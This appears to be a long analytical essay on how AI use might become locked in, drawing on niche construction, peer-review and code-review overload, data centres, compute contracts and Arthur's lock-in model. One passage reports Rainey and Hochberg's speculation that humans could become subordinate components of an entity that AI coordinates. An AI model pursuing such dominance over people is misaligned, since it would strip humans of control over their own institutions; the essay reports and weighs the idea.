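In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) tested whether natural selection can occur without reproduction. Standard accounts of selection require heredity, meaning that offspring resemble their parents. Papale and colleagues replace heredity with what they call memory, any stability over time in the mix of types in a population. Reproduction is one source of memory, and a lasting change to the environment can be another.

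In the simulation, the environment produces two types of unit, A and B, at random. No unit has a parent. Each unit leaves a mark on the environment that makes further units of its type more likely, and A leaves a stronger mark than B. At regular intervals an extinction wipes out every unit, so only the marks carry over.

B starts with twice A's production rate. When only A can alter the environment and resources are unlimited, A still makes up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B can also alter the environment, but half as effectively, and both draw on the same limited resources, B leads at first and A needs more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share.

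The advantage has limits. In another set of runs, the two types start with equal production rates, but B lasts twice as long as A. If A is twice as good as B at altering the environment, they end up about equally common. If A is four times as good, it dominates before the first extinction.

Papale and colleagues also ran the simulation on a grid of 100 compartments, only one of which produced A at the start. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring compartment instead of disappearing. B again lasted twice as long, but only A could alter the environment. A dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost taken it over after 35.

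Something similar could happen with software. Suppose a company deletes all its programs every few years and chooses new ones, but keeps its files. It will tend to choose programs that can open those files, so one kind of program can stay dominant even though none of the new programs descends from the old ones. A kind of AI model could persist in the same way. If a developer withdrew a model, the documents, procedures and habits that people had built around it would remain, and might lead them to choose another of the same kind.

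The simulation shows that this is possible in principle, but little more. Each type's mark favours that type because the rules make it so, and someone would have to demonstrate the same effect for AI. The marks also outlast every extinction, whereas a beaver dam needs upkeep, as do many of the procedures companies build around AI. Papale and colleagues leave the effect of fading marks to future work. There are only two types and no new ones appear, so the simulation can explain how an existing type becomes common but not how a better one arises. It addresses the origin of life, and Papale and colleagues mention corporations and social institutions only as possible further cases.

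### Foresight

The objection that people, presumably unlike beavers, can see a trap coming is harder to answer, because the people in these adoption models have no foresight. In Lambiotte's model, they look at what others earn now and do not consider what they themselves would earn after switching. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions as a possible extension, and Frigerio and colleagues also say that a different switching rule could change the results.

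Planning ahead could greatly change the outcome in Lambiotte's model. In a population that relies fully on AI and has lost its skill, suppose AI-assisted work earns 0.6 and expert work without AI would earn 1. Full reliance is stable at these values. If skills adapt over about five weeks, the timescale Lambiotte uses as an illustration, a worker who stops using AI and practises earns less than the AI users for the first four and a half weeks and makes up the loss by about the eleventh week. Anyone who planned a few months ahead would therefore stop using AI. The population keeps relying on it because everyone copies what earns the most today.

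It is harder to be patient when skills change slowly. If skills took five years to adapt instead of five weeks, the same worker would need about eleven years to end up better off, and few people could wait that long.

Foresight also helps less when the environment is shared. In the earlier illustration with a = −0.2 and g = 0.5, an AI user in a fully adapted environment is 0.3 better off than a non-user. One person who quits does not change the environment, so even someone who understood the whole process would keep using AI. Leaving would become worthwhile only if a group acted together, or if an employer or a government acted for it. Foresight can even speed up adoption, since an employer who expects everybody else to use AI may redesign jobs around it before most people use it.

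So foresight is a good reason to distrust models in which people lose their skills without noticing, and a weaker reason to distrust models of shared institutions. But what people do with foresight can still count as niche construction. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* explicitly includes choices in its definition, and Laland argues that organisms change their environments using information, some of it learned.

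### Could humans and AI become one individual?

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg go further and ask whether humans and AI could merge into a single unit of evolution. Biologists call such a merger a major transition. In one such transition, around two billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and their descendants became the complex cells of plants and animals. The partners, which had once reproduced independently, now reproduce together, and selection acts on the combination.

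*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a scenario in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information. Rainey and Hochberg point to early signs, including AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partners, and their growing dependence on it for memory and decisions. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they suggest that humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. The Max Planck Institute calls the idea speculative and says the outcome will depend more on how societies and governments shape the relationship than on the technology.

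The early signs are all examples of niche construction, and none of them requires a new individual. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation to become a new individual. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested a simple way to arrange this by copying algorithms from parents' AI devices to their children's devices.

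The 2026 paper places this idea among what Rainey calls autogenic transitions, in which a lineage produces a new component from within and then reproduces together with it. The origin of the complex cell does not qualify, because its partners came from separate lineages. There is no clear case of a whole new individual arising this way from an artefact, but living bodies do sometimes generate new lineages. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, for example, began as one animal's cells and now spread and evolve as they pass from animal to animal.

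Rainey describes three routes by which AI might be involved:

- Persistent AI systems that do not reproduce could change the conditions under which humans evolve. Current language models broadly fit this description.

- AI systems could copy themselves, vary and evolve as lineages of their own, and then form partnerships with humans, as microbes have done with each other.

- Children could reliably inherit AI systems that derive from their parents' systems, so that each family's combination of people and AI had its own line of descent.

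Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Only the persistent AI route resembles the present, and it changes selection without producing a combination of humans and AI that reproduces. So even on Rainey's account, today's AI is part of the human environment but not yet part of a new organism.

If a transition happened, the humans might not be in charge. One of the two original microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its genes, while the other gave rise to the nucleus that controls it. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is calmer, and notes in the Max Planck statement that the parts lost their autonomy in many past transitions, which nonetheless produced more complex and stable forms of life.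 Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a combination of humans and AI could meet the evolutionary conditions and still need further organisation to count as a single mind.

### Effects on human genes

AI could also affect human genetic evolution by changing who has children. Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, reviewed the possibilities in 2024. Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways* lists some of the predictions, including selection on attention spans and personality types and a faster trend towards smaller brains. In an article that Worldcrunch republished, Brooks says human brains have shrunk over recent millennia and suggests that writing and shared knowledge reduced the need for individual memory. AI might continue the trend. Smaller brains would make births safer, and people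 could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to AI.

Brooks warns that these predictions may well be wrong, and concludes that AI's genetic effects will probably be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and on culture. The arithmetic of selection supports this. A gene variant that gave each copy a 1% advantage would need about 460 generations to rise from 1% of the population's copies of that gene to half of them, which is more than 11,000 years at 25 years per generation. Even with a 10% advantage, which would be very strong selection, it would take about 1,200 years.

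## AI output that takes AI to handle

AI makes things like code changes, research papers and job applications easier to produce, so people produce more of them. Somebody has to check the results, but reviewers have no more time than before. They fall behind, and some of them turn to AI to catch up. This can happen much faster than human evolution, since a workload can double in months while a gene variant can take thousands of years to become common.

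In niche construction terms, the writers change the readers' environment. The two groups can overlap, as when researchers review each other's papers, but a reader who stops using AI does not shorten the queue. Shortening it requires fewer submissions or more people to read them.

### Ten reviewers

Suppose a journal has ten reviewers who each work 120 hours a month, and a careful review takes six hours. Together they can review 200 papers a month. If the journal normally receives 180, they can review them all, and they can still keep up if submissions rise by 10%, to 198. If submissions rise by 20% instead, to 216, the backlog grows by 16 papers every month.

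If AI doubles the original number to 360, the reviewers fall behind by 160 papers a month. After six months 960 are waiting, which is almost five months' work. The journal could hire eight more reviewers, cut each review to three hours and twenty minutes, turn away everything after the 200th paper each month, or buy software that does 44% of each reviewer's work. All four would stop the backlog from growing, so AI is the likely choice only if it costs less than hiring, does less damage than hasty reviewing and meets less resistance than a limit on submissions.

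AI reviewing can then increase submissions. If it doubles the reviewers' capacity to 400 papers a month, authors hear back sooner, and some may submit more, until 400 papers arrive each month. Reviewers who stopped using AI at that point would fall behind by 200 papers a month instead of 160. If faster reviewing did not lead to more submissions, AI use by authors would lead to AI use by reviewers but not the other way round, so the process would not reinforce itself.

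Reviewers' work can also grow while the number of papers stays the same. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and that AI has made this sign unreliable. Suppose half of the original 180 papers were so badly written that a reviewer could reject each in an hour. The month's work would be 630 hours. If AI polishes those papers until they all need a full six-hour review, the work rises to 1,080 hours, or 71% more.

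The evidence that AI raised the load is usually better than the evidence that the people who had to deal with it needed AI.

### Code review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the study could compare each one's monthly output before and after, and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

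Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers' output increased by about 12% when they started using AI, and by about 50% at the level of use they had reached by the end. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once, so it could be due to better models, AI code review or something unrelated. He et al. conclude that AI multiplied the company's output per developer by between 1.5 and 2.09.

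| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total volume grew faster than output per developer, so more people must have been writing code. The number of reviewers grew by about the same factor as the number of writers, so the doubled load on each reviewer came almost entirely from higher output per developer. AI accounts for at least half of that increase. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the company was unusually keen on it and set no spending limits, so the effect elsewhere is probably smaller.

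It is less clear that the reviewers needed AI. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, as if capacity were fixed, and approved most of the extra ones without comment. But a developer can probably handle more than three a month. The timing also weakens the case for the loop, because AI review overtook human review within months of the mandate, while output per developer did not approach double until the tenth month. The company may have adopted AI reviewers out of the same enthusiasm that led it to use AI to write code, before the backlog made them necessary.

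Delays built up during 2025. At the peak, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from the first commit to the end of the process. Delays then shortened, mainly because the company sent fewer changes through careful human review. The human reviewers got no faster. Among changes that a person commented on, one in ten still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

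Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. Much of the human reviewing may also never have been necessary, in which case the company could have reviewed less without using AI. Reversals and quick fixes are crude measures, and they miss slower damage such as code that people can no longer maintain.

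The adapted review process did not favour developers who used AI. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests got an automated review, whether or not the developer had used AI that month. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than comparable ones by the same developer. So the changed environment put pressure on reviewers, while the pressure on developers came from the mandate.

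### Peer review

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and in early November STOC listed 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, compared with 8 if there had been 800 submissions. Submissions to ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in two years.

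The STOC committee's explanation is that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The counts alone cannot confirm this. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says the number of papers was rising well before AI, as computer science became more driven by metrics and researchers split their results into the smallest publishable pieces.

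An editor of the journal TMLR invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The journal already doubted these papers, so they are weak evidence about the average submission. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for computational linguistics, received roughly 17,000 papers in May 2026. According to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38% came from authors with no available publication record, and some were outright spam.

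Human capacity can sometimes grow, however. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, but tripled its programme committee to 28,000 members. The number of papers per member therefore fell by about a third, although the new members may have been less experienced.

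AAAI tried out AI reviews that year anyway. In the survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

The closest test of whether reviewers need AI is a randomised experiment at ICML, another machine learning conference, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). ICML banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help from them. The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or the reviewers' confidence, though reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where the rules allowed AI.

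That counts against the idea that reviewing at a conference with 24,000 papers depends on permission to use AI. It is weaker evidence about whether reviewing depends on AI use, because 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. Decisions and scores also do not measure how many hours the work took, and a shortage of hours is what should drive reviewers to AI.

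Replacing human reviewers entirely with AI would lose some of the criticisms that people make. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated each other far more than human reviewers did, so a fourth AI reviewer would add fewer new points than a fourth person would. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, which is a good reason to use them alongside people.

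Kostakos expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. The premise is true, but the conclusion also depends on conferences agreeing to consider every submission.

Sometimes a single paper makes a reader turn to AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying the paper is so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked an AI model, Astra, what one of the proof's main components achieves, and it pieced together its answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

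Moshkovitz needed AI to understand the proof, but checking it doesn't require AI, because it comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a conventional program can verify each step. Much of the difficulty in understanding the proof came from the writing, which an author can fix. STOC now warns that it may reject papers for poor exposition without a full review, and TMLR has given clear writing more weight in its criteria.

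### Putting back a cost

Writing a paper used to take months, and that limited how many people submitted. STOC's rules for 2027 restore some of the cost and add a limit:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.

- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk.

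According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Making the video takes authors an afternoon or more, but reviewers do not have to watch it, so the rule need not add to their work. The rule works as long as faking a talk is harder than giving one. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), also by Fortnow, judges that an AI-generated video would be prohibitively expensive for now.

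The cap restrains a few very productive authors but doesn't limit the number of authors, and submissions more than doubled while it was in force. They might have grown even more without it, and some of the 1,665 may have dropped out at the video deadline. Fortnow worries that the cap will hurt students whose advisers write many papers, and that judging talks will hurt authors who are not native speakers of English.

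Along with its limits, STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs, look up earlier work and follow technical arguments, provided that the judgement remains their own. It made submissions public partly so that reviewers could put them into a language model without breaching confidentiality. TMLR also combined limits with AI. It announced annual quotas for authors in June 2026, and within a month, in July, it began giving every submission one AI review in addition to the human ones. The AI review covers only whether the work is sound.

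ACL Rolling Review's policy, which applies from October 2026, goes further in restoring the effort required to submit a paper. It limits the number of papers under review to what its reviewers can handle. Each submission has to supply a qualified person to review or help run the process, and papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining places. In the ten-reviewer example, this would be like requiring every paper beyond the 200th to come with six hours of reviewing. Volume could then double without a queue. Finding enough qualified people is hard because so many of the new authors have no publication record, and the service plans to train them through mentoring.

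Limiting submissions creates less lock-in than using AI to review them. A conference that uses AI to keep up with 1,665 papers needs it for as long as that many arrive. If it instead holds the number near 800, its committee can decide each year whether to use AI.

### Job applications

The same sequence occurs in hiring, where applicants are the writers and recruiters are the readers. According to Walker's figures, applications per hire have nearly tripled since early 2021, though AI is only one of the causes. There is better evidence on how much the applications are worth to employers.

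Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal along with a price. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement. Before language models were common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

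After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. The platform had introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Among proposals written with that tool, the better tailored ones took less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market as it was before language models and simulated it without written signals. Workers in the top fifth for ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. This was partly because able workers tended to have higher costs, which hurt them when employers could compare little besides price.

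Losing a way to tell applicants apart does not automatically push employers towards AI. In the simulation, employers came out very slightly ahead, because a 5% fall in average wages made up for hiring less able people. Workers bore the losses. But this was a market for small one-off jobs with many bidders, and an employer filling a permanent post would presumably mind a bad hire much more.

AI screening doesn't solve this problem if it only reads the same text. Software can rank 291 applications in minutes, but if the writing no longer reflects ability, the ranking won't either. The software may also rank text higher when a similar model wrote it, as Xu and colleagues found.

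An interview can supply new information, and Fortnow says that some companies now use AI for the first interview and many use it for a first pass through the candidates. But a recruiter with too many applicants could instead interview a random sample, or set a task that takes an hour to do and a minute to check.

University departments are considering limits much like STOC's. Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test how well the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. A candidate with thirty AI-assisted papers would then have little advantage over one with three. Fortnow also sees a case for using AI to read the files, since it would be more thorough than committees are, but suspects that departments would be uneasy about handing the job over.

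### Security patches

The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that AI tools find security flaws in software faster and more cheaply, and that more emergency patches follow. The software's maintainers have to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone who runs the software has to install it, preferably before an attacker finds the same flaw. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

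Patches alter core systems, so rushed ones can fail, and experts told the newspaper that such failures had become a major cause of some outages. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage. The evidence that AI raised the load is strong here, since a twentyfold increase in a year is hard to explain otherwise, but AI's part in any particular failure is uncertain.

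None of this shows that defenders need AI to install patches. Much of the delay comes from testing a fix on the systems it will change and finding a time to take them offline, and an organisation can speed up both with more staff or simpler systems. Defenders probably do need AI to look for flaws, because attackers can use it too and would tend to find a company's weaknesses first if the company searched by hand.

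STOC can limit each author to five papers, but a similar cap on flaw reports would not help a software company much, because the flaws it ignored would still be in its software. The company could ask researchers to report flaws more slowly, which would make patching easier but give attackers more time.

On the other hand, a properly fixed flaw stays fixed, whereas a conference receives new papers every year. The surge should subside if AI is mostly finding mistakes that have sat in old software for years, since those will run out, but it won't if new code, much of it now written by AI, adds flaws as fast as the tools find them.

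## Infrastructure, software and contracts that outlast a decision

A power station is harder to undo than a conference's submission rules, which can be rewritten every year. If everybody stopped choosing AI, the data centres, software, websites and contracts would remain as an ecological inheritance for whoever came next. How strongly they drew people back to AI would depend on how long they lasted and whether they had other uses. Anything that helped everybody equally, like the tidied company records, would not keep people using AI.

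### Data centres and their power supply

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency projected they would use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030. That is a constant draw of about 114 gigawatts. The projection assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already stated, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

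The chips wear out first. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and better chips can make old ones uneconomic sooner. If a company bought the same number of servers every year and each lasted six years, half would be gone three years after it stopped buying. But AI data centres have grown fast, so most of their equipment is new. If purchases had instead been growing by 50% a year, about 77% of the servers would still be running after three years, and none after six.

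Power plants and grid connections last much longer, commonly 25 to 40 years. The agency projects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. However, if the data centres closed, factories or heat pumps could use the spare electricity, although other customers might have to pay for the extra capacity before it was needed.

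Gas plants at data centre sites are more closely tied to AI. Some US developers are building them because grid connections take too long. The IEA estimates that these plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre demands. A plant with no grid connection has only one customer, so its owner has a strong interest in keeping the data centre running. Only about a fifth of these US projects had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images.

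The parts most specific to AI tend to be the shortest-lived, and the longest-lived parts mostly have other uses. Cancelling a project before construction avoids the problem altogether. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) recommends requiring environmental risk assessments for any major expansion of AI infrastructure. It lists path dependence among the ways AI could amplify environmental harm.

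### Software that AI wrote

Most programs written by AI do not need AI to run, so they would keep working on the day AI disappeared. Programs that call an AI model as they run, for example to sort incoming email, would stop at once unless they had a fallback.

Software can stay in use after the skills that produced it become rare. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because a surge of unemployment claims was overwhelming state computer systems more than 40 years old. Individual lines of code usually disappear faster. In 2016 the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson found that half of the lines in a group of open-source projects were gone after a little over three years. At that rate, about an eighth of today's AI-written code would remain after ten years.

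But whoever writes the replacements needs to understand what they are replacing. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the essential part of a program is its programmers' understanding of why it works as it does, which documentation cannot fully convey. He considered a program effectively dead once its team broke up, even if it still ran, and thought a new team would usually do better to start again than to revive it. If AI wrote the code and people barely read it, there may never have been a team that understood it.

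A simpler problem is that software can grow too large to maintain without AI. Suppose a company has 50 engineers who can each maintain 40,000 lines of code without AI, or 2 million lines in total. With AI, the company expands its software to 5 million lines. To give up AI, it would have to hire 75 more engineers, or else delete 3 million lines or leave them unmaintained. The company loses little by deleting code if customers can do without the features.

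How well people can take over software that AI has maintained for years is still mostly guesswork, because little such software exists yet. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed most code changes but commented on few of them, so human understanding of the code has probably declined but not disappeared.

### Websites and interfaces for AI agents

Web pages disappear more easily. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Without maintenance, adaptations for AI agents, such as rewritten product descriptions or machine-readable versions of a page, would probably become outdated at least as quickly.

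They also do little harm to people who browse without an agent, as long as the ordinary page remains. The change locks in AI use only if the owner neglects or closes the route for people without agents. If a town hall stops answering its telephone because most residents send an agent, the loss of the telephone service matters far more than the agent's interface, and removing the interface would not restore the service.

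An interface can last for decades if someone keeps paying for it. France launched Minitel, a network of home terminals, nationally in 1982 and didn't close it until 2012. According to *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Minitel may have delayed the spread of internet connections there. The internet still replaced it, even though millions of households already had a terminal.

### Long contracts

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has signed some of the largest computing contracts. On 10 November 2026 it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total it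 gave a week earlier excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The next year's commitments alone exceed that. But revenue had grown 47% since the previous quarter, so the comparison will soon be out of date.

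Some of Anthropic's commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic reported on 2 November, $213.8 billion (about 24%) depends on contractual conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

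The terms vary. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about an earlier confidential prospectus, says the Google commitment runs to July 2033 and the Amazon commitment to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than it promised, it has to pay the difference. But its agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, was largely cancellable at 90 days' notice.

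Computing capacity costs more when the buyer can leave sooner. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching donations. A company that expects demand to grow therefore has a good reason to commit to multi-year contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile for growth, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

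A contract can also end when one side runs out of money. Bankruptcy can cancel a debt but leave in place the infrastructure the debt paid for. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, several owners of fibre-optic networks went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground and later carried internet traffic cheaply.

Rough lifetimes for these remains, assuming that people stop choosing AI, are as follows.

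| What remains | Approximate lifetime | Value to people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5 to 6 years | Low |
| Power plants and grid connections | 25 to 40 years | High, if they can serve other customers |
| AI-written software | About 3 years for half of the lines; decades for some systems | High, while somebody can maintain it |
| Web pages for AI agents | Often less than 10 years | Low |
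| Computing contracts | Up to 19 years | None directly |

### When past spending changes behaviour

Money a company has already spent, or must pay regardless, is a sunk cost and not by itself a reason to keep using AI. Suppose a company has signed a five-year contract for AI computing at $10 million a year, payable in full even if it uses none. Running the system costs another $2 million a year in staff and software. If the system saves only $1 million a year, the company should switch it off, because it owes the $10 million either way and would lose another $1 million a year by keeping the system on.

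If the system saves $7 million a year, the firm should keep it, even though signing the contract was a mistake. Before signing, the firm would have had to spend $12 million to save $7 million. Now stopping would avoid only the $2 million, so keeping the system leaves the firm $5 million a year better off. This form of lock-in ends when the contract expires. The full $12 million then counts again, and a firm that calculates correctly will leave.

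Anthropic's customers owe nothing under its contracts with Google and Amazon, so the contracts can affect them only through prices. A company that must pay for computers even when they sit idle gains by selling time on them at any price above the extra cost of running them. If demand for AI fell, long contracts could make AI cheaper and slow the drop in demand. Because these low prices would not cover the cost of new machines, they would last only until the contracts ended or the seller failed.

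People also respond to sunk costs when they shouldn't. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer arranged for randomly chosen buyers of a university theatre's season tickets to get a discount. Those who paid the full $15 attended about 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with about 3.3 for those with a discount. Everyone had the same right to attend, so the full-price buyers presumably went more often to get their money's worth. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. A manager who has just bought an expensive AI system may push staff to use it for similar reasons, but this study suggests that the pressure would fade.

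### Arthur's model of increasing returns

A contract binds only until it expires, but a practice can persist without one because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Buyers also gain more from a technology the more people have already chosen it, perhaps because it has improved with use or has more accessories.

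Suppose each buyer values the technology they prefer, A or B, at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. At first, people buy the one they prefer. But if A gets ahead by more than four buyers, those who prefer B also choose A. With 15 earlier buyers of A and 10 of B, for example, someone who prefers B would get 10 + 5 = 15 from B and 8 + 7.5 = 15.5 from A. From then on everybody buys A, so its lead keeps growing.

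In general, buyers give up their favourite once its rival's lead exceeds d/r, where d is the strength of their preference and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. Until then, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. One technology's lead is certain to exceed d/r eventually, and with these numbers that takes 25 buyers on average. The two technologies are equally likely to win. If earlier adopters added nothing, neither would win, and the market would end up evenly split.

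The less popular technology can win by luck. If 60% of buyers naturally prefer technology A, its rival B still has about a 12% chance of taking the whole market.

Reversing the outcome gets more expensive as more buyers choose A. When A's lead has just reached five, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 per buyer is enough to make those who prefer B choose it again. After another 100 buyers have chosen A, its lead is 105 and the subsidy would have to exceed 50.5 per buyer.

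This depends on the assumption that Arthur's adopters count for ever. If purchases instead wore out, so that only the latest 40 buyers affected a technology's value, A's lead could never exceed 40, and the subsidy needed by those who prefer B would never rise much above 18. Each new purchase of B would also reduce the lead by two, because an old purchase of A would drop out. After 19 subsidised purchases in a row, people who prefer B would choose it without help. By the same reasoning, a technology whose benefits come from chips that last six years should be easier to dislodge than one whose benefits come from standards or laws that nobody replaces.

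The model fits a contest between two AI systems better than a choice between AI and working without it. Both of Arthur's technologies start from nothing, whereas working without AI already has centuries of habits, training and institutions to support it. To overcome that lead, AI would have to be better at some tasks from the start. Arthur's buyers also consider only current value, so a large company that could afford to lose money for a few years might break a lock-in that those buyers would leave in place. Lock-in also depends on each extra user making a technology more valuable, which would not happen if wide use lowered its quality.

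### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of such a lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David described its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). On early typewriters, the bars that struck the paper tended to jam, and the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. Better machines soon removed the problem, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY machines. Employers bought the machines that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout.

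August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed paid for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work. If so, employers were passing up a quick profit. David took the Dvorak layout's failure to show that an inferior standard had become locked in.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's study was badly designed and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, was probably involved in it. In a 1956 study for the US government, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak layout, and they needed about 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they trained further alongside a group of QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved more. Defenders of the Dvorak layout have accused Strong of bias. Liebowitz and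 Margolis also cited ergonomic studies that found at most a small advantage for Dvorak, and noted that QWERTY had beaten several rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s.

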